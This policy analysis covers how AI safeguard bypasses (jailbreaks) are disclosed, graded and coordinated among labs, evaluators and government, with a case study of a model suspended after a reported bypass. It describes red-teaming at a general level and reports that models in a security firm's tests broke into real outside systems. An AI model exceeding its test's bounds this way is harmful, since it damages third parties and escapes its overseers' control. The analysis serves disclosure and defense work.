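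The order's description of the clearinghouse doesn't mention safeguard bypasses. AI is relevant to the clearinghouse mainly because it has made software flaws much easier to find. A bypass isn't obviously a software vulnerability, and a hosted model has no patch to distribute. The government could define vulnerabilities broadly enough to include bypasses, but the order doesn't require it to.

The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle in mid-July and said it was already receiving and prioritising flaws. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that the Treasury would manage it and that officials had worked with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute on a platform for outside reports. CyberScoop calls the platform new and shortens its name to "VINTS", but the full name it gives is that of VINCE, which CERT/CC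 already runs. If it is the same system, a FLARE-AI report about a bypass and a Gold Eagle report about a software flaw could reach the same institute, which would make it fairly simple to add bypasses to the government's programme later.

Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Geller reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that experts thought the government had oversold it, but expected it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

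### What outside evaluators promise

Organisations that test AI models have started to publish their own disclosure rules, so that labs know in advance how findings will be handled. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, is a detailed example from a nonprofit evaluator.

Transluce treats a finding as a security vulnerability if it is reproducible, people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could soon do real harm with it, and a specific fix is feasible. Most weaknesses in safeguards don't meet this standard, but universal bypasses and severe weaknesses involving cyberattacks or biology generally do. Transluce normally tells the developer about these first and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If the flaw may transfer to other models, Transluce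 may also tell other developers and the companies that host the model.

Transluce treats behavioural flaws differently, including flattery, manipulation, extremism and a model's tendency to notice that it is being tested. It decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice, considering whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make one in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. Users can protect themselves from a manipulative chatbot by choosing another product, and attackers gain little from knowing about the flaw, so there may be no good reason to delay disclosure.

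The distinction is sensible, but the 60-day rule may not apply to a universal bypass that nobody knows how to fix, because the rule requires a feasible remedy. Such a bypass could be the most dangerous kind. It fits better under a separate exception, which lets Transluce withhold information that would do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone make a chemical weapon, particularly for open-weight models that nobody can patch.

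Transluce may also share only some of its attack prompts with the developer. It can then use the rest to check whether the fix works on the weakness in general or only on the examples supplied.

Under another exception, developers that offer researchers no legal safe harbour, or have repeatedly retaliated against them, may get no advance notice. This puts the finder's threat from the repeated game into a written policy, so labs have a reason to behave well that doesn't depend on guessing how an annoyed researcher will react. However, binding non-disclosure agreements can override the whole policy. A lab can demand one in return for special access to its model, and evaluators often make their most serious discoveries through such access.

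The policy follows AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find.

### Four announcements of one problem

In May 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real outside systems while the security firm Irregular was testing their hacking ability. The labs had no common date for disclosing the breaches. The test machines had live internet access, but the models had been told that they were in a simulation. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular over the setup. The breaches were not safeguard bypasses, since nobody had tricked the models into ignoring their safeguards.

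*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the four labs about the breaches in late July. The labs then disclosed them separately over about seven weeks. Google was last, confirming in September that Gemini had got into three companies' systems. Irregular did not confirm that all four disclosures concerned the same issue until after Google's.

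Until then, people could easily think that four labs had independently lost control of their models. As Constantin observes, that would reflect what the models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment reflects how a supplier was managed. A joint statement in August would have given the public a much more accurate picture.

All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which describes its agreement as a way to exchange information confidentially. Such exchanges don't necessarily lead to a public account. Separate announcements about a real bypass could also put labs that are slower to fix it at risk.

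Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines for doing so (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the US and China did not. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak.

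The promise may not cover most bypasses. If a researcher finds a universal bypass that nobody has used to cause harm, a lab could reasonably say that no serious incident has occurred. The Frontier Model Forum's brief similarly reserves formal incident reports for events that meet a defined threshold, and recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and early warnings. A lab could therefore follow both texts and still keep an unused bypass to itself.

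### Proposals for something better

Researchers have been designing alternatives since at least 2024, when Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that disclosure programmes should accept safety problems as well as security holes. A recurring difficulty is that a lab can dismiss a report by saying the model was never meant to behave otherwise. The researchers proposed that developers publish fuller documentation of what a model is for, which would give the public a written standard to judge it against, and that an independent panel settle disputes. Zhu and colleagues report that the group tried out these ideas with hundreds of participants at the DEF CON hacker conference.

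*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommended a standard report format, disclosure programmes at every major lab with legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure to distribute reports to everyone affected. These measures would make public the terms on which labs accept reports and, through flaw databases, some of the reports. FLARE-AI is a first version of the shared infrastructure, but legal protection still depends on each lab.

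Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and put an independent organisation in charge. Their clearinghouse would take reports all year, check who is submitting them, and grade every bypass on a single scale that the labs helped write. It would notify all affected labs and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo just long enough to allow a fix. The finder could then publish under their own name and collect a bounty funded by the labs.

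The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how often people find bypasses, how severe they are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them. CERT/CC's 2025 notice does not include fix times. Such statistics could put pressure on slow labs without revealing any bypass techniques.

The clearinghouse would have to publish the age of unresolved reports alongside the average time to fix, because that average leaves out bypasses a lab hasn't fixed. If a lab fixed nine bypasses in five days each and ignored a tenth for 300 days, its average would still be five days. The clearinghouse would also need to define a fix. Otherwise, a lab could count a report as fixed after blocking the exact prompt in it but none of the variants. An outside retest with some prompts held back, as Transluce does, would make that harder.

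Timing could also reveal information to attackers. If a lab receives only two reports in a quarter and its statistics show that one remains open, an attacker learns that a working bypass exists. Publishing after a delay, or combining data from several quarters, would reduce this risk.

In the shorter term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each lab to publish its grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a lab overruled the expert, a senior manager would have to approve the decision, and published totals would include it. This would be much easier to set up than a new institution.

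### Leaks from a central store

A clearinghouse that knows about everyone's unfixed bypasses is an obvious target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and a tool that keeps no central copy has an advantage here. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration hadn't explained how it would protect sensitive data. In November 2026 the Treasury's financial crimes bureau had to take systems offline after a hack, and it hadn't disclosed what information the attackers might have accessed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*). Those systems were separate, so the hack is weak evidence about Gold Eagle's own security, but the Treasury leads both.

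The longer reports stay open, the more bypasses a leak from a clearinghouse would expose. Suppose a clearinghouse receives 100 bypasses a year and deletes the details of each once every affected lab has a fix. If fixes take 14 days, it holds about four unfixed bypasses at any time (100 × 14/365). If they take 90 days, it holds about 25. Faster fixes therefore protect users directly and also make the clearinghouse's records less useful to a thief.

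However, deleting old reports conflicts with another part of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan. They want the clearinghouse to host shared datasets for training classifiers, which would mean keeping large collections of attacks. Many of these attacks would still work on open-weight models or on models from labs with partial fixes. It would be safer to separate dataset hosting from report handling, so that someone who broke into the training data didn't also get the newest reports.

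### Antitrust and liability

Competitors who exchange information privately have to consider antitrust law, which forbids collusion. The Frontier Model Forum designed its legal arrangements partly to address this concern. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls such legal obstacles to security sharing "a myth", because US antitrust agencies have said for over two decades that legitimate cybersecurity sharing is lawful.

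That answer is strong for software flaws and probably good for bypasses, but it is less certain for a bypass that produces dangerous chemistry advice, which isn't a cybersecurity matter in the usual sense. Labs would also have a weaker defense if they used the same meetings to agree on prices or release dates. Narrow rules about what members may share, like the Forum's, should keep the legal risk small.

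The Internet Governance Project objects to government clearinghouses for a different reason, arguing that they have failed to deliver useful information in time. It cites the chronic underperformance of AIS, a federal system that shares threat data automatically. A clearinghouse for safeguard bypasses would be worse than an email between two engineers if it took three weeks to pass on a warning.

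Liability is a more serious obstacle. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its flaws to Gold Eagle. AI labs have the same worry about reports of bypasses. The Frontier Model Forum says companies will share less if sharing information automatically triggers a duty to report to a regulator.

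Lawmakers could protect sharing, for example by barring plaintiffs from using a lab's warning to another lab as evidence of its negligence. A broad protection would also shelter a lab that reported a bypass and then did nothing for a year, so a better rule would protect the report but still hold the lab responsible for how long it took to act. Careful labs might welcome a record of their response times, since proof that they fixed a bypass in two days would help them in court.

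### Labs that don't take part

All of these channels are voluntary for labs. The Forum's member list doesn't include SpaceXAI, whose Grok models did worst in FAR.AI's audit, or any Chinese developer. In its February update, the Forum said it planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other leading AI developers.

A coordinator can warn labs that are not members. CERT/CC wrote to DeepSeek and X without requiring either to join, and DeepSeek was the only company whose reply it published. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could also warn non-members, though a lab with no duty to keep the embargo might be more likely to leak the report.

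If the lab does nothing, the coordinator's only remaining option is to go public. For a minor bypass, it can publish the technique, as CERT/CC did. For a dangerous one, it could instead name the lab and state that a serious bypass has gone unfixed for, say, 60 days, without describing the method. Attackers would learn that a bypass is worth searching for, but customers and regulators would know which company to question.

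## What happened when a bypass of Claude Fable 5 reached the US government?

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a bypass of Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, and Amazon reported the bypass to the US government. About a day later the model was offline everywhere, and it stayed offline for almost three weeks. CNAS notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

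### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. When Fable 5's classifiers block a risky request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots as proof. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that getting the model to continue after a refusal isn't a true bypass, because separate classifiers still stop the most dangerous material.

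The UK AI Security Institute's result was harder to dismiss. On the day of release, Davies posted that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Within hours the testers got harmful answers to single questions, and after two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a harmful task. CNAS adds that Anthropic reported this work in Fable 5's model card, the document that describes a model and its tests. The institute and Anthropic had therefore both told the public about a partial bypass without explaining the method.

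On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about what Amazon's researchers had found. By the next morning, at least five other companies had called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement lets members warn each other about bypasses. It isn't clear whether Amazon used that agreement before calling Bessent. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

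Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 pm the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off all users, who lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

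On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a limited number of trusted users to use Mythos 5 again, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What each side said

The government hadn't published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, so what is known of its reasons comes mostly from unnamed officials and a post on X by the presidential adviser David Sacks. Tom's Hardware quoted the post, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported much of the rest. Anthropic made most of its case in writing, and unnamed sources added some details.

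| Point in dispute | Anthropic and people close to it | Officials and people close to them |
|---|---|---|
| The release | Officials knew about it in advance and explicitly approved it | Anthropic knew a bypass was possible and released the model anyway |
| The request for a fix | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model |
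| The evidence | The order gave no specifics, and officials described the bypass only verbally | A partner that both sides trusted had reported it |
| The severity | The bypass was narrow, and other models could do the same things | It unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities |

Both accounts of the refusal may be partly accurate. Anthropic could have declined to pull a model from hundreds of millions of people within 90 minutes and still been willing to work on a fix. Sacks said the administration issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic patched the bypass.

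The outside evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view of how severe the bypass was. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. Other security experts later wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same issue. Anthropic also ran the tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same software flaws.

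But the company's first statement mentioned only minor, previously known flaws that the model had identified. The fuller account on 30 June added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's own rules for Fable 5 list exploit development among the high-risk activities that its classifiers should block, so officials had some reason to call this a safeguard failure. The code probably gave attackers nothing new, because all eight other models that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of the dispute was about whether a safeguard failure matters when it doesn't make anyone more dangerous.

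### The announced fix

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to work with the government. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that the company wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning, but that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged the changes inadequate and prompted further fixes.

The resulting retrained classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, by Anthropic's count, but refuses more routine coding work. When the technique still gets through, Anthropic expects the answer to lack the detail an attacker would need. Fable 5 users see a notice when the classifier blocks a request, so an attacker can tell that an attempt has failed.

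According to Anthropic's summary, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". This and the official's account could both be true if CAISI thought well of the safeguards overall but still wanted this technique closed. FAR.AI's July audit gives some independent support for the safeguards' strength, since none of the bypasses it found was universal on Fable 5, but it wasn't a test of the narrow technique that Amazon had reported.

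| Subject | What Anthropic published on 30 June | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Amazon researchers | Their report |
| Bypass | The kind of output it produced | The prompts and the software flaws involved |
| Fix | A new classifier, with its block rate for this technique | The block rate for variants and the number of tests |
| Side effect | More false refusals in coding work | How many more |
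| Government testing | CAISI's overall opinion | Its results, and what officials found wrong with the earlier changes |

Withholding the prompts makes sense, but most of the other missing facts would help people check the fix more than they would help attackers. The rate of false refusals, for example, is almost useless to an attacker. The block rate for variants is a harder case, because a low figure could encourage someone who can make many attempts.

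Anthropic had been less careful with the method on 12 June, when it publicly summarised the technique in a single clause before it had a fix. The risk was small because nobody could use the bypass on Fable 5 while the model was offline, and other models did the same work without a bypass. But Anthropic was trying to show that the finding was trivial, which was hard to do without describing it, and any lab publicly arguing over severity has a similar reason to reveal more than it otherwise would.

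### The severity scale

The dispute was hard to settle partly because people had not agreed on how to grade the severity of a bypass. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July. This Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

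| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools he already has | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks it works on | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
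| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. A bypass with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the provisional level, for instance if the bypass becomes much worse in combination with another one, but can't lower it.

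Publishing a bypass raises its total score because its discoverability score goes from zero to the maximum. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A bypass that scores 3, 2 and 2 on the three axes other than discoverability has a total of 7 while a trusted finder keeps it private. If somebody posts it online, the total rises to 11, even though the bypass itself has not changed.

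This matters much less after a complete fix. A bypass that no longer unblocks anything presumably gives no capability gain, so it stays at CJS-0 on the repaired model even if published. It could still score highly on another lab's model.

The rule for discoverability is also ambiguous when a bypass is easy to find but the person who found it keeps it confidential, because confidentiality suggests a score of zero and ease of discovery suggests full marks. Fable 5 may have been such a case. CNAS reports that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had bypassed the model within days, so Amazon's discretion alone would have been a poor guide to how many people could find a bypass.

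CNAS proposed four axes of its own a few days earlier. It distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a ready-made prompt, which is useful because many people who can copy a prompt couldn't build one from a description. It also grades depth, meaning whether the bypass works only for a single answer or throughout a long task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, though depth was the main difference between the UK testers' first and later results.

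### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools that exist on the day of the assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had bypassed a model's safeguards that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the bypass would have been serious. A bypass that produced the same result today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain would be zero.

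By the same reasoning, Amazon's bypass would probably be rated CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything in the report. That rating is convenient for the company that drafted the scale, but it is also sensible if the aim is to estimate how much extra harm attackers could do.

But with a moving baseline, if one lab releases a capable model with weak safeguards, bypasses of every other lab's models are rated less severe, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Each lab could then point to the others as a reason not to hurry with a fix.

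### Who keeps the score

A scale that companies maintain for their own products has a credibility problem, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues. The rule against lowering a score gives some protection. But if the lab does the scoring, it also decides whether the capability gain is zero, which would end the assessment.

Resilient Cyber would prefer to bring the work into an existing multi-party effort, such as the AI scoring system that the security nonprofit OWASP is developing. The article's author, a founding member of that project, acknowledges the bias. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are represented there too, but so are US government agencies and MIT.

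The article also draws on two decades of experience with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. CVSS doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The article cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, and CISA has dropped CVSS as the basis for federal patching deadlines. A bypass score could mislead people similarly. The same technique is far more dangerous against an AI agent with access to a company's production systems than against a customer service chatbot, but none of Anthropic's four axes covers that difference.

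In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that it grades bypasses by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, criteria that closely resemble those in Anthropic's draft. The Forum's backing makes a common standard more likely, and no single lab would own it. But the Forum's members are the companies whose models the system would grade.

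### The government as a player

When a government can halt a model, any disclosure could badly hurt the lab's business. The order against Fable 5 came days after Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing, and it affected companies and hospitals as far away as Britain. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was still on hold in early July while the company held daily technical talks with the government about releasing it. One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

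People who find bypasses also gain a new kind of leverage. If a lab dismissed their report, they could previously only threaten to publish the bypass, which would help attackers. Now they may be able to get the model halted by going to officials, without telling attackers anything. A competitor could abuse this. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also develops its own models.

An example with invented numbers shows how this might affect the lab's choice. Suppose a suspension does the lab 100 units of harm. If the lab privately tells officials about a bypass it has just fixed, they suspend the model 10% of the time, so the expected harm is 10. If it patches silently and officials hear about the bypass from somebody else, they suspend the model half the time, because they now distrust the lab as well. If r is the probability that somebody else tells them, the expected harm from silence is 50r,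 which is less than 10 when r is below 0.2.

A universal bypass that took one team months to find might well have an r that low, but r was close to 1 for Fable 5, since several companies were calling officials within three days of the release.

No public evidence shows that any lab has hidden a bypass because of what happened to Fable 5, but successful concealment wouldn't leave any. Anthropic had said at launch that testers would probably find bypasses, and an official later complained that the company "knew a jailbreak could happen" and released the model anyway. Other labs may conclude that officials will hold such candour against them, which gives them a reason to hide bypasses. An administration official told Axios that models below the level of Mythos weren't considered a national security threat, so the incentive is probably strongest for labs with the most capable models.

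There is better evidence that the episode encouraged companies to notify the government privately. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown "would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Afterwards Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant bypasses, give them its threat reports before publication, and take part in the government's clearinghouse. The promises don't define "significant". If Anthropic used its own scale to judge significance, a bypass that a trusted finder had kept confidential would score lower and be less likely to reach officials. Early contact also doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid a shutdown, since by Anthropic's account the government had approved the release it halted three days later.

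The effect on public announcements was mixed. Axios reported that Anthropic's post playing down the Amazon report made relations worse during the dispute. After the two sides reached an agreement, the company published far more about this fix than labs usually do, along with a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block and a new way to report cyber bypasses. Unlike a lab whose bypass never makes the news, Anthropic had little choice but to acknowledge the fix, because its customers had just lost the model for weeks and knew why.

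One case can't show how officials would treat a different company. Anthropic was already suing the government over a Pentagon blacklisting, and a couple of weeks earlier the White House had threatened it with export controls over who had access to Mythos. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement "a fragile truce". Officials might have phoned a lab on better terms with the administration and given it a week to fix the problem.

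A rule that halted every model with a known bypass couldn't work. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Anthropic had made a similar argument on 12 June, warning that such a rule would stop nearly all new releases. It accepts, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process.

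CNAS recommends matching the response to the severity of the bypass. Officials could ask for a patch in minor cases, require broader repairs or identity checks in worse ones, and cut off public access only when the risk justified it. This would also make labs more willing to come forward. If the lab in the example knew that a minor bypass would lead to a suspension only 1% of the time, its expected loss from telling officials would be 1 instead of 10. Staying silent would then have a smaller expected loss only if the chance of somebody else telling them was below 2%.
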